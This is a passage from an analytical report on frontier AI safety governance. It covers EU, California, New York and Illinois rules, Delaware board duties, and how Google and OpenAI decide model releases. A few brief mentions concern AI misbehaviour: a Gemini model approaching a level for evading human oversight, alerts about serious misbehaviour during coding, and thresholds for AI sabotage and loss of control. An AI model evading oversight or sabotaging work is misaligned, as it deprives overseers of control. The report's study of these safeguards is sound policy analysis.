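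The Code also normally requires independent external evaluators to test a model before it goes on the market, in addition to the developer's own staff. These evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must reach their conclusions free from its control. The Code does not specify how much of an evaluator's income may come from one developer. Evaluators' access can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the Code treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission.

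A developer can do without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as an earlier one that meets the Code's conditions for a safe reference. It can also do without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

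The developer includes any available reports from evaluators in its own report to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality obligations permit. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, but any confidentiality terms they accepted to get access limit what they can publish.

### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, places most of its duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework.

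The framework must cover ten subjects. One is how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Another is which internal governance practices ensure that staff carry out the framework. But the developer only has to describe its approach, and the statute does not require a board committee, a risk officer or an internal auditor. A framework under which the chief executive alone approves every release would apparently be lawful if the developer described the arrangement and kept to it.

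The developer can also change the framework. It must publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but the statute doesn't require advance notice. On a plain reading, a developer could relax a rule on 1 March, act under the relaxed version the next day, and publish the change and its reasons on 31 March.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, but the statute defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, so a model used only by the developer's own staff could run for months without a public report. To cover this gap, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

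The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A developer may not punish covered employees for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to investigate. The list of protected recipients does not include journalists. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

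Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, withholding each report from any officer or director accused in it. This is the closest SB 53 comes to prescribing how information reaches the board. It partly addresses Schuett's worry that directors hear about risks only from executives, but it works only if someone files a report.

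California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to comply with its own framework. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005% of a year's sales. If skipping a safeguard that its framework requires saved the company $1 billion, one maximum fine would equal a thousandth of the saving. The AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the same company could owe $600 million. In California, the embarrassment of a lawsuit probably deters developers more than the fine does.

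SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of harm to the public. The definition counts deaths, serious injuries and property damage, and explicitly excludes losses in share value.

### What New York and Illinois add

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It was originally stricter than California's law, but the governor negotiated amendments before and after signing it in December 2025. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* records that the final version adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

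For internal governance, New York's main addition is a specialised regulator. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, will administer the Act and enforce parts of it. The office can also make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). California's statute gives no agency a comparable general power over frameworks. If the New York office uses its power as bank supervisors use theirs, it could eventually ask for more than a description of who is responsible, but this is speculation until it proposes rules.

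Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California nor New York has such a requirement.

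The Act defines the auditor's independence mainly in terms of money. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. The auditor must also disclose conflicts of interest among its staff. The developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the following year, a common concern about paid auditors in any industry.

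The Act gives auditors fairly generous access. They can see everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can make them read the material on its premises and restrict their notes. The developer controls publication, but must publish a summary and a copy with appropriate redactions within 30 days of receiving the report. The copy it sends to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general is also redacted.

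The auditor has to determine whether the developer substantially complied with the law, which requires the developer, among other things, to follow its own framework. If a framework requires the head of safety to approve the monitoring plan before staff use a new model extensively, the auditor can check whether the approval exists, whether it came before that use, and whether the head of safety had the authority to refuse. The Act does not require the auditor to decide whether the monitoring was good enough. Internal audit could answer much the same limited question, and Gomez and colleagues found that this kind of governance audit was missing.

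The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior people to carry out the requirements and given them real power. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers prepare by considering a chief AI safety officer, oversight by the board or a committee, and documented escalation procedures. The Act requires none of these, but if auditors come to expect them, Illinois could end up with something like the EU's allocation of responsibilities without legislating for it. The firm also expects a shortage of auditors, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

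| | EU Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Responsibility inside the company | Four jobs, with a suggested allocation | Developer describes its own arrangements | Developer describes its own arrangements | Developer describes its own arrangements and an auditor assesses them |
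| Compulsory outside check | Evaluation of the model, with exceptions | None | None | Annual audit of compliance |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The directors' duty to oversee

These laws mostly bind the company. Directors' personal duties depend on the state of incorporation, which for Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic is Delaware. The leading Delaware case, from 1996, concerned Caremark, a health care company accused of paying doctors to refer patients. The Court of Chancery reasoned that directors must try in good faith to make sure that information about the company's legal compliance reaches the board. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's Supreme Court confirmed that directors breach their duty if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system,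 or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it.

Shareholders rarely win such cases because they have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. One claim that survived was *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products, laid off more than a third of its workforce and needed emergency investment. A shareholder obtained board records and sued, alleging that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no process that required managers to report problems. Managers had received alarming test results, but the minutes contained no evidence that the board had heard about them.

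Blue Bell answered that it had followed food safety regulations and that managers had briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court found this insufficient. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves. The court allowed the case to continue without finding the directors liable.

This might apply to a company whose main business is frontier AI. If its board had no committee for catastrophic risk and no regular way of hearing about failed evaluations, the company would look a lot like Blue Bell. The argument is a little harder to make about Alphabet, which has many other businesses, but a company's size does not rule out such a claim. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let a similar one proceed against Boeing's directors over aircraft safety.

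The duty is much less useful against a board that has a reporting system but makes a bad decision. Directors who receive a thorough safety assessment, discuss it and approve a risky release have done most of what Caremark requires. Delaware courts have also been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to foresee business risks, as in the 2009 case over Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages. They are stricter about lawbreaking, so SB 53 may have more effect than its fines alone would. A developer that ignores its published framework now breaks California law, and directors who knew about this and did nothing would be tolerating a violation.

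A Caremark claim also belongs to the company. Shareholders sue on its behalf and any damages go to it, so the families of people killed by a pathogen could not use Caremark to sue the directors. A settlement, such as the one Alphabet reached with shareholders over antitrust compliance, likewise remedies the company's loss. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of other people, but Delaware lets only shareholders with a minimum stake sue over that balance. Californian law's definition of a catastrophe excludes shareholders' losses, which are the losses that give someone a reason to sue in Delaware.

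### Why two companies keep two documents

When a state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, every promise in that framework carries a financial risk. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It covers cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. Anthropic kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary statement of good practice, which may go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework.

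OpenAI gives much the same reason as Anthropic for keeping two documents. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks, including where the company does more than the law requires, and the newer document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. Separate documents also make practical sense, because the laws apply to models above a certain amount of computing power, while the Preparedness Framework applies to models with certain abilities. In a single document, OpenAI would have to keep explaining which sense of "catastrophic" it was using.

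Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google appears to use one document, its Frontier Safety Framework, for both legal compliance and voluntary commitments. It published version 3.1 without a press release explaining this choice. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, tentatively welcomes the single document. GovAI researchers had argued earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI did not need to separate theirs. The text of SB 53 supports that view, because it sets out what a framework must cover but doesn't stop a developer from adding stricter commitments, its own definitions or risks that the law leaves out.

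Nathan Calvin argues that Anthropic's compliance framework is a weaker alternative to its Responsible Scaling Policy and contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If the framework does lack such provisions, Anthropic may still be within the law, because SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to internal risks but lets the developer decide what that approach is. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility.

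That defence is weaker than it sounds, because SB 53 already lets a developer revise its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic revised its voluntary policy repeatedly in 2026 and explained the changes, so the legal requirement would have added little work. A second document mainly protects a company from a fine if it breaks an ambitious promise while the promise is still in force. That could be good for safety if it makes companies willing to promise more, but it also means that nobody can enforce the most ambitious promises.

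The OpenAI compliance framework omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to halt development at Critical. It says that OpenAI will not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is too high, and it covers internal deployment only "in some cases". For details of who is responsible, it mostly refers readers to the Preparedness Framework. It also says that OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts, but does not commit the company to doing so.

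The binding compliance frameworks cover a wider range of harms than the developers' other safety frameworks, but they require less when a model falls within their scope. OpenAI's counts much smaller disasters and includes harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework no longer covers. Anthropic's covers cyber attack, for which the Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold.

Google's approach also has a drawback, because a cautious lawyer will want a framework to contain as little as possible if everything in it is enforceable. The GovAI researcher finds the governance section of version 3.1 thin and notes that outside parties take part only "as needed". One document is better than two if the company is willing to put firm commitments in it, but Google has included rather few.

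### Which document a regulator can enforce

California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its frontier AI framework. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose. Anthropic's is the Frontier Compliance Framework, and Google's appears to be its Frontier Safety Framework. In Europe, signatories send their full frameworks to the AI Office, which uses them as evidence when enforcing the AI Act. OpenAI has published only a summary of its full framework, so outsiders cannot check the company's conduct against the full text.

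SB 53 applies to voluntary policies to a limited extent, because it prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever they make them. If OpenAI announced that it was following the Preparedness Framework while knowingly ignoring it, the attorney general could sue over the announcement. An honest promise that the company later abandoned would be much harder to challenge in court, because the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

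The attorney general might also argue that a voluntary policy is a frontier AI framework whatever the company calls it. California's law defines the term broadly, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy both seem to fit. The companies would reply that the law requires one framework and that they have said which one it is. No court seems to have decided the question.

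The choice of document will matter more in 2028, when the Illinois audits begin, because the auditor has to check compliance with the framework that a developer publishes under the Act. If OpenAI is still using its compliance framework for this purpose, the audit need not cover whether it stopped developing a model at the Critical threshold. Likewise, an auditor at Anthropic would not have to check whether the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approved a risk report when the Responsible Scaling Policy required it.

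## Google and Alphabet: a safety framework inside a conglomerate's compliance system

Google trains its Gemini models in its Google DeepMind division and also sells advertising, cloud computing and phones. Its parent, Alphabet, is a holding company listed on Nasdaq. If a test at Google DeepMind produces a worrying result, the wider organisation already has lawyers, compliance officers, security engineers and a board committee for risk. Schuett wanted AI developers to have many of these roles and structures. But Google has published little about which of these people can stop a release.

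### The route of a release

Gemini 4 Argon, which Google introduced on 30 September 2026, is a useful example because it came close to several thresholds. Google's framework normally requires staff to assess a new model before its first release outside the company. They test it for particular threats and compare the results with alert thresholds, which Google sets a little below the critical levels so that it has time to prepare. If a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. They then estimate the residual risk, and if the model has reached a critical level, they also write a safety case.

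According to Google's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyber attack and biological weapons and the tracked level for evading human oversight. Someone then had to decide that the safeguards were good enough.

Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that "approves model releases". The report does not name the forum's members or chair, or explain whether the forum votes or whether a safety specialist can block a release. The forum belongs to the division that builds the models, where Schuett would expect people to feel pressure to meet release dates. It may still be very strict, but outsiders have no way to tell.

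When Google adds a model to a product, such as the Gemini app, the product goes through further reviews, some by forums for particular kinds of application and some by a central group of risk experts. These reviews give Google a second chance to catch a problem, though by then an earlier forum has already approved the model.

The AGI Futures Council sits above the forum. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The council's members come from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board, but Google does not name them. The council advises the board and management on long-term opportunities and risks, including technical safety, scientific "moonshots" and spreading the benefits of AI. Google does not describe it as having any power over releases.

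The council might still be quite valuable, because it gives some directors a regular reason to discuss advanced AI with the people building it. It does less to address Schuett's concern that directors depend on executives for their information, since executives also attend.

Formally, Alphabet's board as a whole is ultimately responsible for overseeing risk, including the strategic, execution and human rights risks of AI, according to the company's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Seven of the ten directors count as independent under Nasdaq's rules. The others are the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

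| | Members | Published role | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Not named | Approves model releases | Presumably, by withholding approval |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors, not named | Advises the board and management | None published |
| Risk and Compliance Committee | Roger Ferguson (chair), Marty Chávez, Robin Washington | Oversees legal, policy, reputational and operational risks | None of its own, but it can investigate and report to the board |
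| Full board | Ten named directors | Ultimately responsible for overseeing risk | Yes, in principle |

The table shows that outsiders can name every member of the bodies furthest from the decision but no one on the forum that makes it.

### A board committee from an antitrust settlement

The Risk and Compliance Committee was created because of a shareholder lawsuit unrelated to dangerous AI. The shareholders accused Alphabet's leaders of failing to keep the company within antitrust law, and Alphabet proposed a settlement in 2025. Alphabet offered no restitution, according to Mary Kohler, a lawyer who wrote about the settlement for Bloomberg Law. It promised instead to invest $500 million in compliance and to move general oversight of risk from the board's audit committee to the new committee.

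Alphabet is reportedly spreading the money over ten years, which would be $50 million a year, or about $1 in every $8,000 of its 2025 revenue of roughly $400 billion. That can pay for many compliance officers, but it is not a large expense for a company of this size.

Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* charter, which the board adopted on 22 October 2025, requires the committee to meet at least four times a year and keep minutes. The committee can investigate whatever it thinks necessary, with full access to Alphabet's records, facilities and employees, and can hire its own advisers at the company's expense. Managers with authority over risk and compliance may speak to it at any time. These are strong powers of access. A senior compliance officer who believed that Google DeepMind was playing down a test result could go straight to Ferguson, and the committee could send in outside experts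 without management's permission.

The charter gives lower-level evaluators no such right. The committee also does not approve models. It can recommend that the board approve the appointment of risk or compliance executives, but the charter does not require it to do so or give it a say in dismissing them.

The same three directors make up the audit committee, which Ferguson also chairs. That committee met 13 times in 2025. The new committee, which had existed for only ten weeks, met once. Sharing members helps the two committees coordinate, and the audit committee still reviews major risk exposures under Alphabet's *Audit Committee* charter. But three part-time directors have to do the work of both committees. At large banks, the Basel Committee expects the chair of the risk committee not to chair any other board committee.

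The committee's charter never mentions AI. The committee does oversee legal compliance, so a breach of California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act would clearly concern it. Google also appears to use its Frontier Safety Framework to comply with SB 53, so the committee probably oversees whether staff follow the framework too. Its role is less clear when a release breaks no rule but is still too dangerous. The committee could treat this as an operational or reputational risk, but its charter excludes risks that the full board oversees directly, and the board has claimed AI risk for itself. The settlement therefore affects AI safety only indirectly, and how much depends on how the directors divide their work.

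In 2026 a shareholder proposed adding oversight of AI to the audit committee's charter. The board opposed the proposal, arguing that its committees already covered the risks and that its directors had enough technical and scientific depth without prescriptive mandates. The proposal got less than 4% of the vote. The founders hold most of Alphabet's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, so a proposal they dislike cannot easily pass. But a proposal to give every share one vote got 31% at the same meeting, which suggests that most other investors didn't support the AI proposal either.

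The board's argument is partly right. Alphabet now uses AI in nearly everything it does, and a committee could not oversee it alone. The directors also include John Hennessy, a computer scientist, and Frances Arnold, a professor of chemical engineering and biochemistry who would presumably follow a discussion of a pathogen evaluation better than most directors. Neither sits on the Risk and Compliance Committee, whose members work in investment and corporate finance, although any director may attend its meetings. But when the whole board is responsible for a risk, no particular director has to ask about it, and catastrophic risk must share the board's time with acquisitions, lawsuits, data centres and the rest of the agenda.

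### The approver without a name

Google added a three-sentence governance section to its Frontier Safety Framework in version 3.1. Google describes its internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and says it has allocated responsibilities across all levels of the organisation. These responsibilities include legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating problems.

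*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI researcher, points out that Google still does not explain how it divides decisions among its staff, how concerns move up the company, whether anyone can stop a release, or how it settles disputes between teams. The researcher likes other parts of the update, including the tracked levels and the tighter security.

Elsewhere in the framework, the important decisions go to "the appropriate governance function", which decides whether the residual risk is acceptable before an external release or a high-risk internal use. It also reviews important changes to a safety case, and can exempt a small release to trusted testers from the usual capability assessment if it finds the remaining risk acceptable.

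This function may be the Launch Review forum, but Google has not said so, and the forum's published job is to review launches. Google launches nothing when its own researchers start using a model to automate their work. The forum or another group may handle such cases, and it matters which, because the riskiest uses of a very capable model could begin inside the company.

Google used to be more specific about who would approve a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. Version 2.0 of the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) gave as examples of reviewing and approving bodies the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust and Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, would also periodically review how the company was applying the framework. The first version, from May 2024,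 does not seem to have named an approver.

Even version 2.0 was loosely worded. Google DeepMind introduced the councils with "such as" and connected them with "and/or", so it could have sent a plan to only one of them. But a journalist who wanted to know who had approved a plan could at least have asked the three named councils. By version 3.1 Google had removed the names, and it no longer states who approves a response plan.

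Version 3.1 requires the unnamed function to approve more decisions than version 3.0 did, although Google now reveals less about who gives that approval. In version 3.0, Google treated its misalignment thresholds as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 has a tracked level for misalignment, and when a model reaches it, Google can't release the model externally or put it to high-risk internal use until the function accepts the residual risk.

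Google could leave the names out and still describe the function by its role, for example as a committee that includes the head of safety and needs that person's consent. There are ordinary reasons to omit names, but they don't explain omitting the role. Companies reorganise often, and under SB 53 Google might have to publish and justify a change every time it renamed a council. Staff might also worry about harassment.

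The approver's anonymity matters more because the framework leaves much of the decision to their judgement. Google admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation", and for misuse it allows the approver to consider whether rivals' models are similarly capable and less protected. Two careful people could apply this standard to the same safety case and reach opposite conclusions, so the outcome depends heavily on who the approver is and what incentives they have.

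At least once a year, Google also reviews whether the framework is still suitable and whether the company has followed it. Gomez and colleagues found that AI developers largely lacked this kind of check. But Google does not state whether internal auditors perform the review or whether the people responsible for following the framework assess themselves. The results go to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", which could include the board committee.

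If a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with government authorities, possibly before the public hears about it. The word "unmitigated" limits this considerably. Google need not tell anyone under this clause if it judges that its safeguards have dealt with the risk, even though a government might most want to check that judgement.

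### DeepMind's failed bid for autonomy

The GovAI researcher also noticed that the framework is now written in the name of "Google" rather than "Google DeepMind", as in earlier versions. This may only reflect the law, since Google is the company regulators would hold to the framework. It also fits a longer history of DeepMind becoming less separate from its owner.

Google bought the London start-up DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, arguing in part that a single corporation should not control very powerful AI. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had failed. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to create Google DeepMind.

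A separate legal structure might have given DeepMind's safety staff a reporting line that did not end with Google's chief executive. It is uncertain how much protection this would have offered, because DeepMind would presumably still have needed Google's money and computers. The attempt to create one failed, so executives at Google and Alphabet still have the authority to overrule DeepMind researchers who argue against a release.

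### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April that the company had not published a card because it considered the release "experimental".

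Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the missing card appeared to break several of Google's promises. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, pointed to commitments Google made to the Biden administration in 2023 and a G7 code of conduct it pledged to follow in 2024. Google had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, which include a promise of public transparency. Google replied that it had tested the model internally before release. It did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the British or American government AI safety institutes had tested the model, although it had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

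The card appeared on 16 April, three weeks after the release. The next day, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that one AI governance expert had called it "meager" and "worrisome". Dataconomy reported that other experts were disappointed that the card did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework, and noted that Google kept some of its safety findings for a separate audit. The first version did not mention outside testing either. On 28 April Google added a reference to external testers but did not name them.

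Google's defence depends on the word "experimental". A developer could reasonably delay a full report on a prototype with a few dozen testers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was open to the public, and PauseAI describes the "preview" that finally came with a model card as essentially the same model. A promise to publish a report is weak if the company can postpone the report by relabelling the release.

The dispute is evidence about whether a large compliance organisation keeps voluntary promises about AI. Google had the lawyers and the procedures, and it still published the model card late. This does not show that the model was unsafe or that Google had failed to test it. The episode also weakens the case for simply naming committees, since version 2.0 of the framework had named three councils two months earlier and the card was late anyway. Publishing the card was not strictly the councils' job, however,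 because the framework did not promise a report on each model.

### How Google documented Gemini 4

Google did considerably better with its next major model. In November 2025 it published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covered the framework's risk areas one by one. In its *Progress Report*, Google added that the British AI Security Institute had early access to Gemini 3 and named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the independent evaluators.

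Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report for Argon. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyber attack and manipulation. It also covers Google's internal use of AI in research. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro gave outsiders no comparable information.

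Mowshowitz welcomed the report's length but found it frustrating, because many scores lacked the context needed to interpret them and Google sometimes switched between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead. He also noticed an industry trend towards "holistic" assessments, in which a company runs many tests and forms an overall view. He thinks this works at a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely at one that only pretends to take safety seriously. So far he has found the practical decisions at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reasonable.

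The timing was also better, though not perfect. Google first gave Argon only to a set of trusted cyber defenders. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* quotes the company as saying that it was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access. Dragan and Popa (2026) set out Google's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on 13 October, at about the time of the wider release. The safety report is dated October, so the first defenders apparently had Argon before the report was public. That is much easier to defend than what happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because only a small group chosen by Google went without a report.

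Google released four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks. It introduced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, again for selected cyber defenders at first. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) describes Carbon's safeguards as an extension of Argon's. By Google's own figures, Carbon succeeded more than twice as often as Argon at generating secure code, and alerts about serious misbehaviour during coding work with Google's teams fell by almost 80%. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the fourth model on 18 November, a cheaper one for complex coding and analysis. Google says Neon keeps Carbon's level of protection against severe misuse, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

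At this pace, it matters a great deal when Google has to repeat its full assessment. Under version 3.1, models that share most of their basic training count as versions of one model. A later version needs a new assessment only if it has meaningful new abilities or has materially improved, and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Suppose Google judged Argon acceptable because its filters stopped nearly all attempts to get help with a cyber attack. If a later version had the same filters but were twice as good at finding flaws, the few attempts that got through would be more dangerous, and staff should probably reassess it. If the later version were only cheaper, they might reasonably rely on the earlier assessment, although a lower price also lets an attacker make more attempts. Google does not name the people who decide whether to reassess a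 model either.

The law is at least as likely as Alphabet's new compliance arrangements to explain the improvement since 2025. The EU Code had applied for three months when Google published the Gemini 3 report, and SB 53 had required transparency reports for nine months when Google released Argon. Public embarrassment over Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have helped. Google attributes the longer report to the rapid advance of AI and the need to be more accountable to the public.

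### Does the conglomerate make the judgement safer?

Security is the clearest advantage of being part of Google. A safety framework is of little use if somebody steals the model weights, and Google was defending valuable systems long before it had a framework. In a report to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, Google (2025) describes round-the-clock monitoring of its products and infrastructure, a dedicated insider-threat team, and a programme that has paid outsiders for finding vulnerabilities since 2010. A young company would need years to build these defences, though they do not guarantee that Google reaches the security levels it recommends for its most capable models.

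Like other large listed companies, Alphabet also has its managers prepare a company-wide risk assessment for the board every year, and its board committees keep minutes. If a Gemini model contributed to a disaster, investigators would probably find written records of the relevant decisions. Knowing this may make people more careful about what they approve, and also about what they write down.

A larger company also has a stronger financial incentive to buy safeguards. In the earlier invented example, a developer worth $500 billion had no financial reason to buy a $1 billion safeguard that cut the chance of a ruinous catastrophe from one in 1,000 to one in 4,000. The same safeguard would reduce the expected loss of a conglomerate worth $4 trillion by $3 billion, so the conglomerate should buy it on financial grounds alone.

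This advantage disappears if the conglomerate expects to survive the catastrophe. With the same probabilities, the safeguard pays for itself only if the catastrophe would cost the company more than about $1.33 trillion, a third of its value. Alphabet's many profitable businesses give it more to lose, but they also make it less likely to lose everything. Such a company might well expect to lose less than a third of its value, since people would still need search engines and email.

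Diversification should at least make it easier for Alphabet to delay a release. The company earns money from search, YouTube and cloud computing, and it would not run out of cash if it held back a Gemini model for six months. The restricted launches of Argon and Carbon suggest that Google can tolerate some delay. Its staff also have less at stake in any one release, because a single model affects Alphabet's share price less than it would affect the value of a company that sold only models.

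On the day Google introduced Carbon, Alphabet reported strong growth in cloud computing and particularly weak growth in search advertising, and its shares fell by nearly 10% in after-hours trading, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's new AI model*. If AI is eroding the search business, or investors think it is, executives will feel that they badly need the next model. Alphabet pays its executive officers mainly in shares, and some of their awards depend on how its total return compares with that of other large companies. These executives do not depend on one product, but they are not independent of the business in the way that the Basel Committee wants a bank's risk officers to be.

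Google lets independent groups design their own tests of its models, and it told the OECD that their results go to the internal team and to "governance groups", another set of unnamed bodies. Testers who report that Argon can find a certain kind of software flaw provide useful evidence about the model, but they have not reviewed whether Google was right to accept the remaining risk. The GovAI researcher notes that the framework does not specify when Google will consult outside experts, what role they will have or what information they will receive, whereas Anthropic has committed to external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

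On the published evidence, belonging to a conglomerate helps Google protect its models and keep records of what it did, but there is much less reason to think it makes release decisions more independent. The body that approves releases sits inside the division that builds the models, and the best-protected channel to the board belongs to a committee whose charter was written for other risks. Google could remove some of the doubt by identifying the "appropriate governance function", stating whether the head of safety can block a release, and requiring that any decision to overrule an objection go to the Risk and Compliance Committee. These steps would take little effort and reveal nothing useful to a rival or an attacker.

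## OpenAI: an advisory group, an executive decision and a foundation's committee

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate accepts the remaining risk when the company releases a model, whereas Google does not reveal who does. The one-page Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the procedure. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or delegate then decides, and the Safety and Security Committee, which consists of directors, oversees the result. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI had to make such decisions under far more pressure than it can have expected when it wrote the appendix.

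### How a recommendation becomes a decision

Staff first run automated tests on a new model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group uses the report to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study, such as a laboratory trial run by outsiders. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, how well they worked in tests, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest better ones.

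The advisory group alone approves the threat models behind the thresholds and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is in doubt. It may also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence. But "OpenAI Leadership", which the appendix defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, decides whether to release a model.

Leadership can reject the group's advice without a second review, a written answer to the group or a notice to the directors, and the rejection stands unless the directors step in. Leadership can also decide without the group, which according to the appendix has no ability to "filibuster". A company needs some way to proceed when a committee will not finish its work, but this rule covers ordinary releases as well as emergencies, for which the framework already has a fast track.

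An override would leave some record within OpenAI, which undertakes to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. An employee who thought that leadership had broken the framework could complain through the company's policy for raising concerns. Outsiders would have less information. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major release, but does not list the group's recommendation among the things it will publish.

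The group's weakest point is its reporting line. Leadership appoints the members and the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. OpenAI reasonably wants to combine experience with fresh perspectives, but a member who objects to a valuable release is opposing the person who will soon decide whether that member stays. Members are also senior employees and presumably own shares. In the three lines model, they would belong to the second line, which still works for management.

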